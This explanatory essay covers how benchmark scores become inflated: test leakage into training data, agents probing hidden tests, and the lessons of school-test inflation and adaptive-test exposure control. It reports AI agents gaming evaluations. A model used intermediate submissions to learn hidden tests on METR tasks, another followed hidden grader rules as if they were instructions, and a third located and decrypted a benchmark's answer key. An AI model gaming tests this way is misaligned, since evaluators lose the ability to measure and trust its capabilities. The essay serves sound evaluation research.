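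Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, add that ImageNet has 1,000 possible labels, so a wrong answer leaves 999 alternatives and reveals much less than it would if it left only one. Their best attack on ImageNet gained only about 3 points from 5,000 scores, and they thought a well-intentioned researcher was unlikely to do anything like it by accident.

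### Agents that search for information

These explanations may not hold for an AI agent that has been told to raise a score. An agent can keep a record of thousands of results and design each submission to reveal as much as possible about the hidden test, instead of making small changes to a model that already works. It could also write the voting attack in a few lines of code, which would no longer require a determined human expert.

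The tests also differ, since a rubric criterion usually has two possible verdicts, not 1,000, and many agent benchmarks have far fewer than 10,000 items. Fregonara and colleagues found small effects, but their random search ignored earlier scores when choosing what to try next, and they warn that methods which use those scores could produce more inflation.

An agent may find a cruder method first. Most of the exploitation in AgentPressureBench came from using the answer file, so it is little evidence of whether agents would work out hidden answers from scores alone.

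### When the judge explains its verdict

Some systems return a judge's comments as well as a score, and the model revises its answer in response. A comment can reveal much more than a score. For example, the comment "The answer does not say when to see a doctor" reveals a whole criterion, and after a few rounds the model may have most of the rubric in its context.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had one copy of a language model edit an essay over several rounds while another copy graded it and suggested changes. The grader's scores kept rising while human ratings levelled off or fell. The problem was worse with GPT-3.5 than with the larger GPT-4. Neither model was trained during the experiment, so the feedback in the conversation was enough to cause the problem.

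The gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores also tended to be larger when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. A likely reason is that a judge that can see its earlier advice starts to reward the writer for following it, whether or not the essay has improved. An evaluator can avoid this by showing the judge only the current draft. But the comments still reveal the criteria to the writer, and two copies of the same model may miss the same problems.

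Newer agents can learn about a test more directly than by reading comments. In June 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks, more than 100 of them according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. On some tasks, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same agent set-up.

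METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
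| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Scoring a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success requires a guess about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out avoids that guess, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

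## How test content reaches models through data and the web

A developer can learn what is in a test without submitting anything if the training data already contains the test. A model with a search tool can also find test content while taking the test.

Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but none of ten recent ones. GPT-4 had probably seen solutions to the older problems, although the sample is tiny and the recent problems may have been harder.

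### Four routes and the evidence for them

The simplest route is publication. Anyone can download HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems with reference solutions. A developer who collects code from the web will probably collect the test too. Some models can reproduce published test items word for word, which is strong evidence for this route.

Test content also reaches models through copies and discussions. People quote test questions in papers, translate them and post their own solutions, so deleting the original file from the training data doesn't remove all of the test content. Copies can also affect results without any training. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a search agent can retrieve a page that contains the test question and its answer, then copy the answer instead of working it out.

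The third route, logging, threatens private tests because a company can keep an exact copy of the questions that an evaluator sends to its model. Truong and colleagues describe this as a risk, not as something they observed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists data from users who have opted in among the model's training sources. Some of what people type into Claude therefore does reach training, but this doesn't show that a private benchmark ever has.

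Vendors are the fourth route. Anthropic's list also includes non-public data from third parties and data from labelling services and paid contractors. A vendor could sell a developer tasks that closely resemble a private test, perhaps because the same contractors wrote both. Again, the list shows only that developers obtain data this way.

Recitation alone can't show how a published test item reached a model. If the evaluator had never published the item, recitation would be good evidence that it came through logging or vendors.

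### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes two ways a benchmark can influence training. In benchmaxxing, a developer optimises for a benchmark without training on its test items, for example by writing similar tasks or guessing what the grader rewards. In benchleaking, the test items themselves enter the training data.

A common test for benchmaxxing is to change familiar tasks slightly and see whether scores fall. MaxxBench does this by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Benchmaxxing could explain these drops, but so could benchleaking or the altered tasks being harder.

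Their test for benchleaking is more specific. It uses base models, which have been through pre-training only, and works as follows:

1. Show the model a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation.
2. Let it keep writing after it has answered. A base model tends to continue the pattern with more questions and answers.
3. Compare these with the rest of the test set, ignoring any items that were in the prompt.
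4. Count an item as leaked only if the model wrote the full question, all its options or context, and the reference answer, allowing for differences in capitals and spacing.

An older method gives the model half of a question and checks whether the model can complete the rest, but half a question is a large hint. Here the prompt contains no part of the item the model recites.

The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which the Chinese company Baidu released in November 2026, recited 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions and 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. After answering one OpenBookQA question, it wrote out 15 more in the order of the test file, 14 of them perfectly. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a HumanEval problem, which practice on similar tasks can't plausibly explain.

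The other models recited less of HumanEval: 73.8% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. All four companies could have collected the same public files, so the differences probably come from how well each company filtered its data and how often the test items appeared in it. The differences don't show that anyone included the test on purpose.

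The method can give false positives. WinoGrande, a benchmark of language puzzles, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one can write the other without having memorised it. All four models reproduced 13 to 14% of the benchmark. The method can also miss items that a model trained on but doesn't reproduce.

### How much of the score comes from leaked items

The researchers estimated how much the leaks matter by recalculating each score with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 or less.

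This adjustment is too harsh because it assumes that a model could not have solved any item it recited. It also depends heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, and its stored solutions can differ. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with their stored solutions. Its adjusted score is therefore 78.7% on HumanEval+ and 3.7% on HumanEval, even though it had memorised nearly all the questions in both.

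Another, less severe comparison from the published figures is between ERNIE's accuracy on the items it recited and on the rest. The table below includes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Share recited | Accuracy on recited items | Accuracy on other items | Reported score | Score with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
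| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 99% | 97% | 98.6% | 14.2% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 92% | 86–87% | 91.2% | 17.2% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 76% | 50% | 59.2% | 32.8% |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the 73 questions it didn't recite, so the leak may have added only about a point. On GPQA-Main, the leak may have added about nine points, without which ERNIE would have scored about 50%, close to its three rivals' 48 to 51%.

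These are rough estimates. ERNIE may have trained on some of the "other" items too, which would make the leak look less important than it was. The recited items may also have been easier to begin with.

Baidu's own evaluation had put ERNIE ahead of the same three rivals in several areas, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's report *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026). In its release announcement, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), Baidu offered the model as "a clean research baseline", meaning that it had been through no later training stages, so researchers could compare training methods from the same starting point. But a researcher measuring improvement on HumanEval would start from a score of 100%. A search found no public response from Baidu to the contamination findings.

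### Hidden rules in an agent's reasoning

The same study, a report by Schaeffer and Räuker for R40 Research, found evidence that hidden criteria can end up in a model, as well as questions and answers. Terminal-Bench gives coding agents tasks to complete on a computer and grades the results with tests that the agents can't see. In 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from these hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the task was edited to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the old one.

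*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment and found a smaller difference. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 on 1. When the models were prompted to list the instructions they had received, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6.

One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gave no vocal ranges, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checked. This example alone isn't conclusive, since music textbooks give typical ranges for each voice and a model might guess them. Another limitation is that an automatic judge produced the counts. The contrast with Kimi K3 and the persistence of the old rules are harder to explain as guessing.

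In another task, the model had to calculate the radioactivity of a food sample. It considered an extra correction that it thought might be physically justified, but decided that its instructions forbade this. The task contained no such instruction. Its answer fell within the range the hidden test accepted.

The agent seems to have followed a criterion it couldn't see instead of its own scientific judgement. The criterion was hidden from the agent but not from outside researchers, who could read the tests. It isn't known how the rules reached Kimi K3.1 Pro. It may have trained on the test files or on very similar tasks, or it may have learned the rules from rewards.

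### A controlled experiment on exposure

Finding a test item in the training data doesn't show how much it raised the model's score. The model might have solved the item anyway, or training on it might have had no lasting effect. Comparing scores on leaked and unleaked items doesn't settle this either, because widely copied items may be easier or more familiar for other reasons. Leaked items are also hard to find, since most developers don't publish their training data and searches for exact matches miss paraphrases and translations.

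*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoided these problems by creating new test items and controlling which models saw them. Each item is a small database or Python task with one value missing, such as a threshold, and four possible values to choose from. The right value is arbitrary and linked to a code printed in the task. Nothing else in the task gives it away, so a model that has never seen the link can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. A program inserts the model's choice and runs the result against hidden tests, and only the right value passes all of them.

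For each kind of task, Singh created 1,024 items and trained two copies of each model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to each copy. One copy learned the links for half of those items and its twin learned the links for the other half. Every item therefore had one copy that had seen its answer and one that hadn't, and the effect of exposure is

$$\text{effect} = \text{average over items of } \left(\text{accuracy}_{\text{exposed copy}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{unexposed copy}}\right).$$

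Both copies answer the same item and received the same amount of extra training, so the item's difficulty and the general effects of that training cancel out.

| Model | Task | Unexposed accuracy | Exposed accuracy | Effect (points) | Effect after paraphrase | Effect after renaming fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
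| Gemma 4 31B | Database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Exposure raised accuracy in all four combinations, and the increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. Paraphrasing the tasks barely changed the average effect, but renaming the database tables and data fields reduced it from 6.3 to 4.1 points.

The paraphrase result is less worrying than it sounds because every version of an item kept the same code. A model that had memorised which value went with the code could still use the code as a cue. Paraphrasing an ordinary benchmark question changes the cue, so it might disrupt recall more.

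The size of the effect doesn't transfer to other tests either. If a copy answers correctly whenever it has memorized the link and otherwise picks at random, a gain of 10.66 points means it memorized about 14% of the links (10.66 / 0.75), and a gain of 3.22 points means about 4%. Both rates are low, given that the training data repeated each record 32 times. But Singh set the adapter's strength separately for each combination, and a stronger setting might have produced a larger effect.

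The effect could be larger or smaller for real test items. A model can often work out the answer to a real question, so exposure to it adds less, as with OpenBookQA. But a real answer fits with other things the model knows, which may make it easier to remember than an arbitrary link. The experiment also used extra training after pre-training, so it doesn't measure what happens when a few copies of a test are scattered through trillions of words of web text.

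### A model that found the answer key

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that agents answer by searching the web. The answers are available online in encrypted form, so a search or training run is less likely to pick them up by accident. During one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 began to suspect that it was taking a test and worked out which one. The Decoder reported that the model then obtained and decrypted all 1,266 answers, using only publicly available material.

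This breach of secrecy was total, but it had little effect on the score. Anthropic checked the results of a version in which several agents worked together, and found 11 problems that the agents had solved in unintended ways. The company doesn't break these down in the system card's changelog, so some may have been ordinary searches that turned up a leaked answer. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 problems again. The agents still solved 8, so the score fell by three answers out of 1,266, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

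If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, as in the adjusted scores for ERNIE, the score would have been about 85.94%. Rerunning the problems gives a better estimate of what the agents can do without the leaks, although a single new attempt can also fail by chance. For its best single-agent version, Anthropic used the harsher method and marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. That drop is the same size as the one after the reruns, but some of the three answers might have been correct on a second attempt.

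The effect was small because the agents rarely used leaked answers and could usually answer correctly without them. An agent that had used the decrypted answer key on every question could have scored close to 100%. The leak could also do more damage later if someone posted the decrypted answers where other models' developers collect training data.

Anthropic's correction also covers only the cases the company detected. It found the 11 cases with an improved detection system. An earlier improvement to that system had revealed three cases of cheating on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, that the original had missed. An evaluator avoids this problem by keeping the answer key offline.

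## How school test scores became inflated although the questions were new

Keeping a test's questions and answers offline doesn't stop people from preparing for it if this year's questions closely resemble last year's. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where many states and districts have judged schools, teachers and students by test scores since the 1980s. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) describes one such system. Texas wrote new questions every year and published them only after students had taken the test, but their format and content changed very little.

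Score inflation is an example of Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell described in 1979. The law holds that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Koretz and Béguin don't see this as a reason to abandon accountability, since a system that causes some distortion can still do more good than harm.

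### How a test stops representing its subject

The questions on any test are only a sample of the subject, like the 40 words in Koretz's vocabulary test. This does little harm when the stakes are low, because students who do well on the tested topics usually do well on the others too. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, warn that evidence gathered when the stakes are low can't justify using the same test to hold schools accountable. Once a school needs a higher score, its teachers have a reason to improve performance on the tested topics alone.

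Koretz and Béguin describe this with two weights for each topic or skill. The test weight, $\lambda_i$, is how much the score changes when performance on topic $i$ changes. The inference weight, written here as $\omega_i$, is how much the topic matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Koretz and Béguin doubt that anyone can specify inference weights precisely. But if someone could, and if the score were a simple weighted sum, then changes of $\Delta\pi_i$ in performance would inflate the score by

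$$\text{inflation} = \sum_i (\lambda_i - \omega_i)\,\Delta\pi_i.$$

Suppose a mathematics course has ten equally important topics and the test always covers the same four. Students start at 50% on every topic. Their teachers spend more time on the four tested topics, where performance rises to 80%, and less on the other six, where it falls to 40%. The test score rises by 30 points, but average performance across the course rises only from 50% to 56%. The other 24 points are inflation, even though nobody saw a question in advance and the students did learn more about the four tested topics. If the test covered four topics chosen at random each year, the teachers would not know which six topics they could spend less time on.

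Koretz and Béguin use the term "reallocation" for shifting teaching time and other resources to match what the test covers. Reallocation is legitimate if the neglected material matters little to the conclusion people draw from the score. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues note in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) that it can even be beneficial, as when a school gives more time to an important topic it previously taught too little.

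Coaching means teaching details of the test that don't matter to that conclusion. For example, questions about the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, because students can't work out square roots by hand. One preparation book for the Massachusetts state test therefore advised students to learn the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student who knows these can answer many of the questions without understanding the theorem. Coaching makes even the score on that one topic misleading, whereas reallocation distorts only the conclusion about the whole subject. Scoring rubrics offer opportunities for coaching too. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher who said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

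They treat cheating, such as giving students the answers, as a separate cause of inflation. Cheating usually requires access to the questions or answer sheets, but Koretz told Education Week that reallocation and coaching require only a somewhat predictable test.

Test writers repeat themselves partly because they lack time, money or imagination, and partly to make one year's scores easier to compare with the next. Similar questions also make preparation more effective. Koretz and Béguin cite a 2004 study of questions from the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, in which close variants of earlier questions were generally easier than those that shared only their mathematical content.

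### A district that was given its old test again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools, after the schools had spent four years preparing students for the new one.

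The scores in the table are grade equivalents for the median school. A score of 4.3 is typical of a student three months into fourth grade.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, the median fell from 4.3 to 3.7 when the district changed tests, partly because the new test compared students with a more recent and stronger national sample. By 1990 it had returned to 4.3. But on the old test, the 1990 students scored about four months below the 1986 students. After adjusting for the difference in national samples, the researchers found that the median school scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

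The reading results are less clear. Scores on the old test also fell by about four months, but scores on the new test had barely risen since 1987, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both.

Students might have done badly on the old test because it didn't count. To check this, the team gave about 135 other students a parallel form of the new test a few weeks after they took the official one. The parallel form had the same design but different questions. Students scored within one month or two percentile points of their official results, so low effort is unlikely to explain a six-month gap. This result also suggests that students had not just memorised the official questions. Neither conclusion is certain, because recent practice on the official test may have offset some of the effect of lower effort or unfamiliar questions.

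Differences in content between the two tests can't explain the fall from 4.25 to 3.8, since both scores come from the old test. Changes in the student population can't explain much of it either, because the share of minority students hardly changed on average.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that the study doesn't identify the district or its tests. It blames lax security and cheating for inflated scores elsewhere. The missing names do make the study hard to check. But if teachers in this district had leaked the official questions or corrected the answer sheets, students should have done noticeably worse on the parallel form.

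### Kentucky and Texas against the national assessment

Later studies mostly compared state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by samples of students. Schools have little reason to prepare for NAEP because it has no direct consequences for them. It is also harder to prepare for, because each student answers only some of its questions, which lets it cover more material.

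In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose sharply between 1992 and 1994 while NAEP scores fell slightly, Education Week reported. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues cite an estimate of about three quarters of a standard deviation for the state gain, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 77th. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined how much of Kentucky's gains reflected real learning. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues list this study among those that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP.

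Kentucky's test was based on the state's own teaching standards, so the gap might mean that students had learned material that Kentucky wanted taught but NAEP did not measure. But in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* that matching a test to the standards is not enough to prevent inflation, because even a perfectly matched test can lead teachers to neglect other important material.

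Texas reported gains so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, the gains were 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, similar to those in the rest of the country. The gap between black and white students also shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP, where it ended up about twice as large.

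Klein and colleagues suspected that schools were spending a lot of class time on narrow preparation for the state test, but they had not observed the teaching and did not claim to know the cause. They considered several other explanations:

- **Content:** NAEP and the state test may measure somewhat different skills, although both are supposed to cover reading and mathematics, including problem-solving.
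- **Motivation:** Students may not try as hard on NAEP, but this should affect scores about equally each year and so have little effect on the gains.
- **A test that was too easy:** Some students got nearly everything right on the state test, which could make the gap between ethnic groups look smaller. But it would also hold down the state gains, so it can't explain why they were so large.
- **Who took the test:** Texas excluded more students with disabilities from NAEP over time, which may mean that even the small NAEP gains were too high.

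The same team also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test had almost no correlation (0.02) with its average on a mathematics test that required written answers. Among individual students, the same two tests had a correlation of 0.46. Perhaps schools differed so much in how they prepared for the state test that its averages no longer showed which schools taught mathematics well. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, but chance alone would rarely reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.02.

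Even when the data are good, comparisons like these have a weakness, which is that real learning won't carry over completely to a test designed for a different purpose. Koretz and Hamilton (2003) point this out in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, and therefore consider a simple comparison of two trends useful only when the difference is very large. The difference in Kentucky's reading scores is easily large enough, but interpreting a smaller one requires evidence about which skills improved.

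### What improved in Chicago

*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) presents evidence of that kind from Chicago. In 1996–97, the city began requiring students in third, sixth and eighth grade to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills before moving up a grade. It also put schools on probation if too few of their students met national norms in reading.

By 2000, mathematics scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher than expected from earlier trends and the students' backgrounds, and reading scores were about 0.20 higher. Scores did not rise similarly in other large Midwestern cities. Chicago's students also took a state test with lower stakes. Their scores on it were already rising before the policy and kept rising afterward, but without any clear jump. After accounting for the earlier trend, Jacob estimated that the policy had a slightly negative effect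 on state scores relative to other Illinois cities.

The state test is an imperfect check. Earlier in the decade, schools had treated it as the test that mattered, and local newspapers had published long comparisons of the results, so part of the earlier rise in its scores may have been inflation. When schools shifted to the Iowa test, they may have stopped preparing students for the state test, which could have hidden some real improvement.

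Jacob therefore looked at individual questions from one form of the Iowa test, which Chicago used in 1994, 1996 and 1998. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on calculation and basic number concepts, compared with 1.7 points on more complex skills such as estimation, interpreting data and solving word problems. The Iowa test emphasised calculation more than the state test did, so this pattern suggests reallocation.

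Chicago reused some questions, because the district rotated several forms of the test and only avoided giving the same form two years in a row. Some teachers may have remembered questions from earlier years, but that doesn't obviously explain why scores rose so much more on calculation than on word problems.

In reading, students' success rate rose about equally on every type of question. But it rose by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and only 3.6 points on the first fifth, which suggests that students kept trying for longer. Such effort can raise scores without any extra learning or knowledge of the questions. Jacob estimated that guessing could explain at most 10–15% of the gains, and cited separate research that found more cheating after the policy began but attributed only a very small part of the gains to it.

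### Finding the predictable parts of a test

The comparisons with NAEP show that scores diverged, but not which features of the state tests teachers used. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013), in *The roots of score inflation*, looked for such features in two states' tests. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues adapted their framework to New York's mathematics tests. It has four stages, each of which can narrow what students need to learn:

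1. The state's standards leave out part of the subject.
2. The test covers only some of the standards, and covers some more often than others.
3. The wording of a standard limits what its questions are about.
4. Question writers keep choosing the same content or the same way of presenting it.

New York's standards were substantially narrower than NAEP's framework. The researchers then grouped several years of test questions by standard and ordered them by date. Year after year, the tests omitted the same material, gave more weight to the same topics, and presented material in recurring ways. A teacher could have found most of these patterns in past tests.

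Scores on New York's eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much over the programme's first three years as the state's NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period. State officials publicly called the results misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable. Koretz's analysis for the state also raised the possibility that a technical error in the scoring had contributed to the gains, according to Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards*.

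Jennings and Bearak (2014) found that a few standards usually accounted for a large share of the points on mathematics and English tests from three states, and that students did better on questions about standards that earlier tests had emphasised. By itself, this could just mean that test writers favour important topics, which teachers would cover well anyway.

Changes over time are better evidence. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues cite a study by Shen in which schools, especially disadvantaged ones, improved more on questions that were easier to teach to. In another study they cite, black and Hispanic students in New York narrowed the gap in mathematics scores mainly by improving on predictably tested standards. If the same happened in Texas, it would help explain why the gap between black and white students shrank on the state test but not on NAEP.

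### Gains that other tests confirmed

Some of the gains were real. Texas's fourth-graders improved by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP mathematics between 1992 and 1996, considerably more than students nationally. Their gains on the state test were larger, so the state scores may have reflected both real learning and inflation. Kentucky's fourth-graders improved on NAEP reading between 1994 and 1998, after earlier gains that NAEP results had not confirmed. This improvement was initially in doubt because Kentucky had excluded some students with disabilities, but a federally funded analysis of similar students' state scores concluded that it was as large as first reported (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*).

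These NAEP gains show that a state can improve its teaching while scores on its own test overstate the improvement. They don't prove that accountability caused the learning, since other things changed in both states.

The best-known cases may also make inflation look worse than it usually is. Klein and colleagues chose Texas partly because its gains were remarkable. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable inflation in several states with quite different tests, but recent estimates of average inflation are modest. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024. It found that state scores rose faster by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, compared with 0.08 in two earlier studies.

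They also estimated a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between the two sets of changes, after correcting for measurement error. States that improved more on their own tests tended to improve more on NAEP, which would be unlikely if state gains were mostly inflation. Some of the remaining gap of 0.05 standard deviations may come from differences in what the tests measure. But if the gap kept growing at the same rate for ten years on an unchanged test, it would reach 0.25 standard deviations, about as large as the real gain in some Texas groups.

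### Rubric criteria as predictable questions

Generic criteria in rubrics for language models, such as "says when to see a doctor", are much like predictable question types on a test. A model can satisfy this criterion with a stock sentence, which corresponds to coaching, as when students learn the 3:4:5 ratio instead of the Pythagorean theorem. Wang, Liu and colleagues saw completeness improve while communication got worse, which resembles reallocation.

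The comparison with reinforcement learning fails where it depends on a teacher's judgement. Teachers have to notice a pattern in old tests and then choose whether to teach to it, and some will decide that their students need the theorem. Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to notice or choose, so a model may pick up a recurring criterion, or a judge's habit, that no person has spotted. But a teacher can explain the 3:4:5 shortcut to a class that has never used it, while a reward can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally.

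## How limiting the use of each item or criterion slows leakage

Few testing companies can afford to write a new test for every sitting, so many reuse questions and limit how often each one appears, a practice called exposure control. A question's exposure rate is the share of test administrations that include it. Researchers developed most exposure control methods for computerised adaptive tests, which people can take on almost any day and in which the same few questions tend to recur.

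### Why adaptive tests overuse their best questions

An adaptive test picks each question from a large item bank, based on the person's answers so far. To do this, the software needs an estimate of how likely a person of a given ability is to answer each item correctly. In the model that Eggen (2001) uses in *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing*, this probability is

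$$p_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the person's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates people just below that difficulty from people just above it. An answer to the item then provides this much information about the person's ability:

$$I_i(\theta) = a_i^2\, p_i(\theta)\,(1 - p_i(\theta)).$$

After each answer, the software updates its estimate of $\theta$ and asks the unused question that gives the most information at that estimate. A question gives the most information when the person has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and at that point a question with twice the discrimination gives four times as much information. The software therefore keeps choosing the same highly discriminating questions for people of similar ability.

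Choosing questions this way makes tests much shorter. In Eggen's simulation of a mathematics placement test, the adaptive version placed 88.3% of people correctly with an average of 14.2 questions, while the paper version needed 25 questions to place 87.0%. But a second simulated test, with a bank of 680 questions, never used about two thirds of them. Nineteen questions appeared in more than 40% of tests, and the most used one appeared in 68%.

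### How Kaplan's employees memorised the GRE

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) gave the paper version of the GRE four times a year, with different questions each time. It offered the computerised version almost every day and didn't fully change the questions between days. In late 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the computerised test once each and remember what they could. Together, 20 employees reconstructed 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). (Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, gives the number of test-takers as 22.)

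ETS had maintained that an adaptive test would prevent this because each person gets different questions, but the questions weren't different enough. According to *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group critical of ETS, ETS's president later acknowledged that one or two good memorisers could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage. The overlap among the tests taken by Kaplan's employees was one of her main concerns.

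ETS suspended the computerised test for a week and promised procedures under which "any one question will be shown to smaller proportions of students". The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reported that future versions would also have more item pools and hundreds of extra questions. ETS also sued Kaplan, which paid $150,000 in a 1998 settlement. The judge found that some questions had recurred often enough to make cheating possible, though Viadero reported that ETS had since corrected this.

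The problem recurred on a larger scale during the 2001–02 academic year, when people in China, South Korea and Taiwan memorised questions from the computerised GRE and posted them on websites. An unknown number of test-takers dramatically improved their verbal scores, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002).

### Putting a ceiling on each question

Sympson and Hetter proposed a widely used form of exposure control in 1985. When the software selects an item, it asks that item only some of the time and otherwise moves on to another. The exposure rate is then

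$$P(\text{administered}) = P(\text{administered} \mid \text{selected}) \times P(\text{selected}).$$

If the software selects an item for half of all examinees and the ceiling is 0.2, it should give the item 40% of the times it selects it, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The testing company finds these percentages by simulation before the real test:

1. Choose a ceiling and set every item's probability of being given after selection to 1.
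2. Simulate perhaps 1,000 tests and record how often the software selects each item.
3. If an item's selection rate is above the ceiling, set its probability to the ceiling divided by that rate. Otherwise, set it to 1.
4. Make sure at least as many items have a probability of 1 as the longest test has questions, so that the software can't run out.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the highest exposure rate is close to the ceiling.

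One round isn't enough because when the software skips popular items, it selects others more often, and some of those can then exceed the ceiling.

Exposure control makes the test less efficient because the software can't always ask the most informative question. Eggen measured this loss of efficiency on the 680-item bank, using a test that decides whether someone has mastered a certain level of mathematics.

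| How the software chooses questions | Average number of questions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative, no ceiling | 27.6 | 95.1% |
| Ceiling of 0.45 | 27.6 | 95.2% |
| Ceiling of 0.35 | 27.9 | 95.8% |
| Ceiling of 0.25 | 28.4 | 94.6% |
| At random | 33.7 | 91.0% |

Even the strictest ceiling added less than one question to the average test. The increase is probably small because the bank contains many items that are nearly as good as the best ones. A smaller bank would have fewer good substitutes.

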